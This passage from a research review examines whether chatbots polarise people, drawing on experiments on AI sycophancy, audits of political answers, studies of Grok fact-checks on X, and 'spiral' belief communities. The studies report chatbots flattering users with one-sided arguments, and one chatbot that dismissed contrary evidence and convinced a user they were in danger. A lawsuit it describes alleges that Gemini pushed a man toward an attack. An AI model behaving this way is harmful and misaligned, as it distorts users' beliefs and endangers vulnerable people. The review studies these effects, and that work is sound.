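Part of the gap comes from the design of the audits. Bisbee and colleagues' simulated users kept arguing, so the chatbot could adapt to them over many turns, whereas the Princeton extension measured only how memory changed the answer to a prepared question. Real users seldom argue at such length, and most political conversations in WildChat were brief, often a single question and answer.

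### Whether answers cluster by belief

In ordinary use, the answers lean slightly towards each user's side, but they don't form separate clusters. Suppose ChatGPT would give Democrats and Republicans the same answers without memory, and memory moves each group's answers by 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions, leaving them 0.20 standard deviations apart. Someone who guessed a user's party from the slant of a single answer would be right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. In the rumour model's divided town, someone who heard which claim a resident's friends spread could identify the resident's camp every time.

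The lean would be easier to detect over many answers, because the random variation would average out. With 100 answers whose random variation is independent, the same guess would be right about 84% of the time. Users still might not notice the lean, since each of them sees only their own answers, and they may not be looking for one. Columbia Journalism Review describes interviews with 20 people who all preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

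The Princeton audit covered four days, and no study here followed the same users' answers for longer, so it is not known whether the lean stays the same over months of use. Memory may store more about a user's politics as chats accumulate, or the political details may get lost among everything else. Even a lasting lean would matter for polarisation only if such answers change what people believe.

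## Experiments on whether chatbots drive people apart

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann report a randomised experiment, run in March 2026, on whether agreeable chatbots change people's decisions. Their 1,510 American participants worked on 30 decision tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or estimating a tax bill. The task closest to politics asked for an opinion on a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from earlier research, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

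Each participant completed ten tasks. In each one, they read about a decision and said which of two options they were leaning towards. They were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to first discuss the task for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but the more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

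### An ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann measure polarisation as the gap between the two sides' average choices. In one task, participants have $3 and decide how much to send to a stranger. Suppose those who lean towards sending a substantial amount send $2.00 on average and those who lean towards sending little or nothing send $0.80, so polarisation is $1.20. If people who talk to a chatbot first send $1.90 and $0.90 instead, polarisation is $1.00, and the chatbot has reduced it by $0.20. Because some tasks use dollars and others hours or percentages, the researchers convert all choices to standard deviations before combining them.

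Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot moved each group about 0.1 towards the other, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was reasonably clear in only ten. By the same standard, it widened in one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance could easily produce one such result.

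The chatbot had this effect even though it was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and in every task it was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical. Few experts expected the result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Asked to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, 82.3% predicted that it would push people's choices apart.

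The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as whether to pay to vote. If nearly everyone who leans towards voting would vote anyway, a chatbot that only makes some people waver will appear to bring the groups together. When the researchers replaced these choices with how certain people were about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13, which is still in the opposite direction from the one most experts predicted.

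### Why one-sided advice can moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that this happens because the useful information in the chatbot's answers outweighs the flattery. People who lean one way have usually thought of some arguments for it already. Someone might have three arguments for sending the money and none against. If a chatbot repeats those three and adds two against, it has given more support than opposition, but the person's tally has gone from 3–0 to 3–2. In one conversation, a participant was inclined to sign up for many paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could raise their earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The theoretical models of belief spirals leave this process out because they treat every supporting report as new evidence.

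Several results fit this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. They also became more certain of their final choice, but no more certain that the right choice lay on the side they had first favoured. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to be the cause, because the effect was no larger in tasks that people spent longer on.

The chatbot brought people together less when a larger share of its arguments supported the user. This share predicted the effect better than flattery or general agreeableness did.

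Participants may also have converged because they all consulted the same two models. Most of the tasks have no objectively correct answer, so if those models tended towards particular choices, they could bring people closer together even with poor advice. This matters outside the experiment because users who consult systems with different leanings would not share that influence, though they could still benefit from hearing arguments they had overlooked.

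The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, and the moderating effect disappeared. Polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations lower than without a chatbot, which could be chance, and the margin of error is consistent with an increase of at most about 0.04. Sycophancy therefore increased polarisation compared with an ordinary chatbot, but only enough to cancel the benefit of the conversation.

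If the effect continued in a straight line, a chatbot would begin to polarise people once about 80% of its arguments were on their side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models to see how close models on the market are to that level. All of them favoured the user's side, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot.

### Guns, abortion and other divisive issues

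Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake. Someone who has just decided how many counting jobs to do can change their mind without embarrassment, but people may have held their views on gun control for decades and may share them with most of their friends.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such views in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the model without special instructions. A second group's model was instructed to validate their views, and a third group's was instructed to question them. A control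 group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The control group is well chosen, because its members also spent time with a chatbot but heard nothing about the issue. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot increased attitude extremity (how far an opinion lies from the middle of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

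The chatbot without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The study could have missed a small effect, since even the chatbot told to validate people moved them by less than three points. Neither team found that an ordinary chatbot measurably pushed people apart.

Instructing a chatbot to be more sycophantic made people more extreme on gun control or abortion, but made no difference overall in the economic tasks. One likely reason is that most Americans already know the main arguments on both sides of the gun debate, so a chatbot has little new information to offset the effect of its flattery. Few people, by contrast, have thought much about how to divide a budget between two imaginary racehorses. The two sycophantic chatbots also had different instructions, and the one in the political experiments may have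 been more one-sided.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others agreed or disagreed without giving any. People became more extreme with the sycophantic chatbot than with the disagreeable one only when the chatbots gave facts. Flattery made the conversation more enjoyable, but the choice of facts caused the difference in opinions. This matches Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that one-sided arguments matter more than compliments. A chatbot could therefore harden someone's views in a neutral tone, and removing the compliments would not solve the problem.

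But that experiment compares two chatbots that both tried to influence people, so a gap can open because one hardens opinions or because the other softens them. Iyer reports that users of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots ended up about five points apart, with the disagreeable chatbot accounting for nearly half of that gap. Measuring how much one-sided facts harden opinions by themselves would also require a group that heard no facts on the issue.

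### Quarrels, and what counts as neutral

The choice of comparison matters even more in research on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot over eight turns. One chatbot endorsed the user's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did, while the other disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale of how far they were in the right, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points higher than those who had talked to the disapproving one. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 0.49 points lower.

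Two further experiments used invented quarrels in which most people would blame the user, and found larger effects. In one, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the sycophantic reply affected their judgement equally either way. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI therefore seems to offer little protection against its influence.

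These results show that people are surer of themselves after talking to a supportive chatbot than after talking to a critical one, but they don't show that people would have been less sure if they had talked to nobody. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet support.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. They used a second model to remove any leftover approval from the neutral chatbot's replies. In a 1,099-person study of conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead users to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

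This might mean that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot, which made people reconsider. But if people take neutrality as support, both groups in the newer study may have become equally convinced that they were right. Telling these explanations apart would require a group that talked to no chatbot. The studies also measured different outcomes, and someone can feel entirely justified without blaming the other person more than before.

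If two quarrelling flatmates each asked a sycophantic chatbot who was at fault, both might become less willing to apologise, which would be polarisation on a small scale. Cheng and colleagues questioned only one person in each quarrel, so they could not observe whether this happens.

### Chatbots that argue for the unexpected side

Even if an agreeable chatbot doesn't change people's opinions, it might also affect how they feel about their opponents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 then posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. For example, some Democrats who opposed tariffs talked to a chatbot posing as a Republican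 who also opposed them.

The researchers measured affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Afterwards, it was 5.3 points lower among people who had met an agreeing chatbot from the other party, and 3.1 points lower among people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them, than among people who had met an agreeing chatbot from their own party. The first group mainly warmed to the other party, while the second cooled towards its own, which is a less desirable way to reduce polarisation.

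All of these differences are relative to the agreeing chatbot from the person's own party. Kim and colleagues chose it as the baseline because people mostly discuss politics with people who agree with them. This chatbot also resembles an echo chamber, so the experiment is a further test of reinforcement. People's own positions were no more extreme after talking to it than after talking to any of the others.

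That seems to conflict with the political experiments of Rathje and colleagues, where a chatbot's agreement and disagreement moved opinions in opposite directions. The measurement method may explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a summary of their own statement, which they had checked and could edit. Most people probably agreed strongly with it from the start, which left little room for agreement to rise. But agreement could easily have fallen after they talked to a disagreeing chatbot, and it did not. People may hold firmer views on issues they choose than on issues a researcher assigns them.

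A chatbot can also change opinions through emphasis alone. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans about defence spending before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Three chatbots gave the same budget facts, but one framed them to favour lower spending, one to favour higher spending, and one neutrally. On average, people moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. A system that gave liberals one framing and conservatives the other could therefore drive them apart even if all its facts were correct.

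Some people moved away from the chatbot's position. About a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring lower spending became more committed to their original view, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring higher spending. Their views hardened because the chatbot opposed their values, whereas an echo chamber hardens views through agreement.

There are reasons not to rely heavily on those shares. Some ratings would move outwards by chance, and 178 of the 514 people recruited either did not finish the study or had too few exchanges with the chatbot, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to argue. Wise and colleagues also note that large studies of factual corrections have rarely found such backfire effects. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made people less extreme on average, though a minority may have become more extreme.

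### Which comparisons show reinforcement

The table groups the experiments by what each chatbot was compared with, which makes their results easier to reconcile. It includes only effects on people's own choices and views.

| Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No chatbot | Choices in economic tasks moved closer together (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) |
| Ordinary | A chat about pets | No significant increase in the extremity of political views (Rathje and colleagues) |
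| Told to be more sycophantic | No chatbot | No significant change in polarisation in economic tasks (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) |
| Told to validate the user | A chat about pets | More extreme and more certain political views (Rathje and colleagues) |
| Sycophantic | A neutral chatbot | No more blame for the other person in a conflict (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
| Sycophantic | A disapproving chatbot | Greater conviction of being in the right in a quarrel (Cheng and colleagues) |
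| Agreeing, from the user's own party | Disagreeing or from the other party | No difference in the extremity of people's own positions (Kim and colleagues) |

The best evidence of reinforcement comes from the chatbot told to validate its users' political views. American adults briefly discussed one of four divisive issues with it and were compared with people who talked about something else. No comparison in the table shows that an ordinary chatbot makes people's views more extreme than they would have been without it. Most users also probably receive much less validation than these participants did, since CITP found that real election answers leaned only slightly towards the user's party.

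### Whether people want more agreement

Ordinary chatbots might become more sycophantic if people reward sycophancy. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. They also considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so they are unlikely to look for a less sycophantic source. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot than to a disapproving one.

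Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

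Conlon and Schwardmann found almost the opposite. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could be due to chance. To give the answers real consequences, the researchers used some of them to determine which chatbot a participant would get later.

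The results are compatible because the studies compared different alternatives. An ordinary chatbot is already quite agreeable, so Conlon and Schwardmann measured the demand for more agreement than people usually get. The other teams offered a choice between agreement and either neutrality or criticism. People seem to dislike a chatbot that argues with them, but they also seem to have little desire for more flattery than current products provide. The setting may also matter, since someone who can earn money for a correct answer has a reason to want frank advice, while someone describing a painful quarrel may want sympathy.

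This suggests that pressure from users may keep companies from making chatbots much less agreeable, without pushing them to make chatbots ever more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 among the models they tested. They also found no sign that people turn to chatbots in the situations where chatbots polarise them most. After a conversation, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did. Frequent use doesn't appear to make people more vulnerable to polarisation, though people who are good at taking advice may also use chatbots most.

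### Weeks of use, memory and chosen topics

Most of these experiments measured people's views minutes after a single short conversation. Kim and colleagues surveyed their participants again at least four weeks later, and nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared, though people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue. If the hardening of views fades as quickly, one flattering conversation will do little lasting harm. But real users come back, and each new conversation could renew the effect before it wears off.

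Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing repeated use. Their longest study divided 1,364 people into four groups, which used a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood, but they did not become more certain of their own perspective, and they were no more certain than the neutral group. They also did not become less willing to admit that they might be wrong.

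These findings are evidence against a general drift towards overconfidence, but they are a weak test of a spiral around a single belief. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, and people could change topics between sessions. The findings may not apply to a user who asks about the same suspicion every evening, especially if the chatbot has a record of the previous evening's conclusions.

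The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. But they did not spend less time with others. In the terms of the rumour model, there was no sign that they were cutting ties, although three weeks is a short time for friendships to end.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effect of memory directly. For five days, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. One group's chatbot could draw on summaries of earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them. People noticed the personalisation, but how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than memory.

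After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation. Memory can't have caused this in the group that was meant to have it, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused it. They did not measure whether people became more convinced of their existing views, and results on relationship advice may not apply to politics. They cite research on political persuasion in which tailoring arguments to the individual had a small effect compared with other changes to the model.

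The experiments also differ in how much control participants had over the conversation. Kim and colleagues let participants choose a political issue, and Cheng and colleagues had them discuss a quarrel of their own. Rathje and colleagues assigned the issues. Conlon and Schwardmann assigned the tasks and supplied an opening message that participants could edit.

Assigned conversations could understate reinforcement because they leave less room for selective exposure, the tendency to seek out information that supports what one already believes. Sharma, Liao and Xiao studied this tendency in AI-powered search in 2024, before most of the experiments on sycophancy. A person at home might ask a chatbot only for the best arguments against gun control and never hear the rest, even if the chatbot would have given a balanced answer to an open question. Assigned conversations could also overstate reinforcement,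 because they make people discuss an issue that many of them would never have raised with a chatbot.

None of these experiments combined the conditions that would make a spiral most likely: a political belief that matters to the user, a chatbot that remembers it, and months in which the user can keep discussing it.

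## How beliefs from private chats reach other people

In the rumour model, a claim dies out if nobody passes it on. If a chatbot tells a resident that the hospital will close and the resident never mentions it, the claim doesn't change anyone else's mind.

Chatbot answers reach people outside the conversation. Some are public from the start. Some users persuade friends of beliefs they formed in a chat, or join groups of people with similar ideas. An answer can also reach strangers indirectly, if a company trains later models on text or feedback from users.

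### Answers that both sides can read

Anyone on X (formerly Twitter) can tag Grok in a thread and get a public reply. The rumour model fits these replies better than private chats, because every reader sees the same text. If Anna asks Grok whether Ben's post about a vaccine is true, Ben can read the answer too, so Grok can't tell them different things without their being able to notice.

People often call on Grok to settle arguments. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) classified 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025. About 22% involved fact-checking, and in 19% the user wanted support for their own argument. Some users quoted an earlier Grok answer to an opponent instead of asking again. One user repeatedly asked for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time, and used the lists to build an argument.

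Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in these exchanges, and Grok often defended its answer when a user objected. They formed this impression from reading about a thousand threads and did not measure it. If they are right, the audience may be part of the reason, since an answer that flatters one side of a public argument will annoy the other.

Most replies get few views, though. Half of them had 20 or fewer after 48 hours, and 95% had no reposts, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of about 39,000 views. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found similarly small audiences in 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. The median reply had 44 views, and 77% of users called on Grok only once. The paper suggests that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention.

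A minority of replies reach far more people. The mean in Mei and colleagues' data was 147 views per reply, so the less-read half of the replies accounted for at most 7% of all views. Grok posted about 2.2 million replies in an average week. If replies in other languages averaged as many views as the English ones, a week's replies drew roughly 320 million views in total.

Readers who see Grok's answers also seem willing to pass them on. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) compared Grok's replies with people's replies in the same threads. Grok's got about 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies, but nearly as many reposts, averaging 3.7 against 4.0 for people's. The sample must contain unusually popular threads, because the average Grok reply in it had 39 likes, compared with fewer than one in Mei and colleagues' data. The counts exclude screenshots and answers that users copied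 into their own posts.

### Who asks Grok, and how they take the answer

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks on X between February and September 2025. The requests went to Grok or to a bot run by Perplexity, an AI search company. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. This split by party is clearer than any that surveys find among users of the most popular chatbots.

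Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so Republicans did not have a bot whose ratings favoured their side.

Renault and colleagues also measured how often different raters agreed about a post. The comparisons with human fact-checkers used a sample of 100 posts.

| Whose ratings | Agreement |
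|---|---|
| Two human fact-checkers | 64.0% |
| Perplexity and a human fact-checker | 57.7% |
| Grok and a human fact-checker | 54.5% |
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |

The bots often disagreed with professional fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers also often disagreed with each other. The gap nearly closed in a later version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which used 188 posts and found that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

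Breaking news is harder to fact-check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok. If Grok calls a video genuine in one thread and fake in another, each side can quote the answer it prefers. People with different beliefs could then see different content even though Grok had not tailored its answers to them.

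Wack and Warren studied fact-check requests made to Grok in early 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the posts true. Someone who asks for a fact-check usually has doubts, so Grok seems to have contradicted the asker about as often as it agreed. However, a language model classed about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question. Wack and Warren also did not observe whether anyone believed the answers.

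In an experiment, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, and the accuracy of their beliefs shifted about as much as it does in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Users on X always see the name, so the divided response is probably the more realistic one.

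A chatbot can persuade people who don't share its politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, using the left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checkers that attracted such different audiences when people could choose between them. Both changed how far people trusted political headlines, even among people who saw the chatbot as politically distant from themselves. That distance mattered only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the reader, which gained less trust. People also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong. Neither team tested whether participants told anyone else what they had learned.

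### What Grok replaces

X also has Community Notes, which volunteers write to correct posts. A note appears under a post only if contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful, and every reader of the post then sees it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who compared the programme with its earlier trend. The numbers of requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch.

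If Grok caused the decline, answers that hardly anyone but the asker reads are replacing corrections that had to satisfy people with different views. That would make correction on X more like a private chat. The loss would be limited because notes were rare. In Wack and Warren's data, only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about displayed one.

Grok might also affect whether people fall out, because making disagreement less personal should reduce the rewiring probability. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that called on Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the corrections people wrote themselves and none of those that called on Grok.

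The real contrast is probably smaller. Caramancion included only corrections with at least one reply, but when a user tags Grok, Grok's own answer may count as that reply, so some of the 50 may have had no human response. People may also have directed some of their hostility at Grok instead, since about 8% of the exchanges that Mei and colleagues classified criticised its behaviour. Nobody checked whether the people in these arguments stayed in contact.

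### Groups that form around a chatbot's ideas

The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who took his own life in 2025. The suit alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him to suppress evidence of AI consciousness, and that it sent him to Miami airport to carry out an attack. According to the article, he had not been recruited by an extremist cell or radicalised on an internet forum. Google said the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the allegations are accurate, a person can reach an extreme belief with nobody around who shares it, which cannot happen in the rumour model.

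Other users find each other in online "spiral" or "spiralism" communities. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes their members as sharing a sense that AI is awakening and that this has spiritual meaning, a theme spiritual influencers have also taken up. Some members say their outlook changed during a period when chatbots were unusually sycophantic. The paper calls this period an unintentional natural experiment, but notes that no attempt to quantify its effect is available yet.

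These groups come closest to echo chambers in the ordinary sense, and chatbots may give them an unusual way to recruit. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality. The user pasted the message into many conversations and kept refining it, and the chatbot eventually said that the message had caused "emergent behavior". This user only carried the persona between their own chats, but anyone who posted such a message online would give other people a way to recreate the persona. Spreaders in the rumour model pass on a claim, but this person would pass on a source that keeps repeating the claim after they have lost interest.

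Another user in the same collection still had contacts who disagreed with their belief that the chatbot was sentient. The user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from their contacts as evidence against its sentience, but it dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because of what they had discovered. Losing outside ties therefore cannot explain why this user kept the belief.

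Such cases show what can happen, but not how often. Chandra and colleagues cite the Human Line Project, which has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, so we can't calculate a rate from that figure.

A complete count of cases would not show how often believers convince other people. If each believer convinces fewer than one other person on average, the community will last only as long as chatbot conversations keep producing new members. A forum may grow because its members persuade others or because people who reached the same idea separately join it, so growth alone doesn't show that the belief is spreading between people. Researchers could start by asking members whether they joined the group or had the chatbot conversations first, though members who now see the belief as their own discovery may not remember accurately.

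### When users' beliefs return through the model

Beliefs can also pass between people who never meet, if a chatbot learns from one person's words and then talks to another. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* presents a Bayesian model of this feedback loop and predicts that the population will eventually converge on false beliefs.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how an error could become permanent. Opinions lie on a scale from −1 to +1, with the truth at 0. Half the population starts at −1 and half at +1, so people are right on average, but the chatbot starts at +0.3. In each round, everyone moves 5% of the way towards the chatbot's position, and the chatbot moves 5% of the way towards the average person. After 20 rounds, the two groups are about 0.7 apart instead of 2. In the long run, the chatbot and all its users settle at +0.15, halfway between the population's original average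 and the chatbot's starting position. Because they then agree, further rounds would not correct the error.

Tailoring slows convergence but doesn't reverse it. If the chatbot always answers from a position halfway between its own and the user's, the groups are still about 1.2 apart after 20 rounds, but they keep getting closer. Under these rules they could move apart only if the chatbot's answers were more extreme than the users' own views. Separate chatbots that each learned from one party would also prevent convergence.

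The real-world evidence for the loop is weaker. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions were released. A new model could cause such a drop by steering its users towards fewer ideas. But the full loop also requires those users' narrower ideas to enter a later model's training and reappear in its answers, which would take months. A sudden drop on release is therefore evidence only for the first half of the loop, the model's effect on its users. The paper notes that the mechanism behind the loop is not established and that forces encouraging exploration might counteract it.

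Törnberg and colleagues tested the other half in training experiments, but only with small models and simulated users. No study in this report has followed a belief from people into a commercial model and then on to other people.

Chatbots could make beliefs less diverse and still leave people polarised. A town with twenty explanations for the hospital's troubles might end up with only one if everybody consulted the same chatbot. If each of two political parties had its own chatbot, the town might instead end up with two explanations, each held by an opposing camp.

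### Whether the chatbots are really one source

Leading chatbots are fairly similar on matters of fact. Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted each other on only 13.6% of the posts that both rated in 2025. Wack and Warren later used a Perplexity model to check a sample of Grok's verdicts. When the model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. PsyPost reports a study in which Grok's views resembled those of other leading models, despite its "anti-woke" branding.

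The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, thinks competition explains this. A partisan on social media can spread falsehoods to admirers with few consequences, but a company that wants customers of all political views will lose them if its chatbot is unreliable. He also points to an attempt to make Grok less politically correct, which led it to post extremist and antisemitic material until xAI reversed the change.

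The models' answers stop being similar when the question has no factual answer. Сизов reports that Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of the races in the Convovo test that forced models to name a candidate. Widespread use of these systems might therefore bring people closer on factual questions, such as whether crime has risen, but not on whom to vote for.

### The missing evidence on ordinary conversation

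Public replies restore a tie that private chats lack, because people who disagree can read the same answer and object to it. Communities built around a chatbot's ideas also restore ties, but mainly among believers, and ties like these are how a claim persists within a camp in the rumour model. Shared training also connects people, but they can't cut the connection because they can't tell whose beliefs have shaped an answer.

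Beliefs from private chats probably spread most often through ordinary conversation, which is also the least visible route. Someone asks a chatbot about the hospital in the morning and repeats the answer at dinner. None of the studies here measured this. Measuring it through changes in opinion would take a very large experiment, because even the direct effects on users are small. If a friend picked up a tenth of the change in a user's opinion, an experiment would need about a hundred times as many participants to detect the friend's change as reliably as the user's.

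Researchers could trace a claim more easily than a conviction. They could have a chatbot tell one partner in each of several hundred couples an obscure but true fact about a local issue, then ask the other partner about it a week later. The share who had heard it from their partner would be a first estimate of the transmission probability for something learned from a chatbot.
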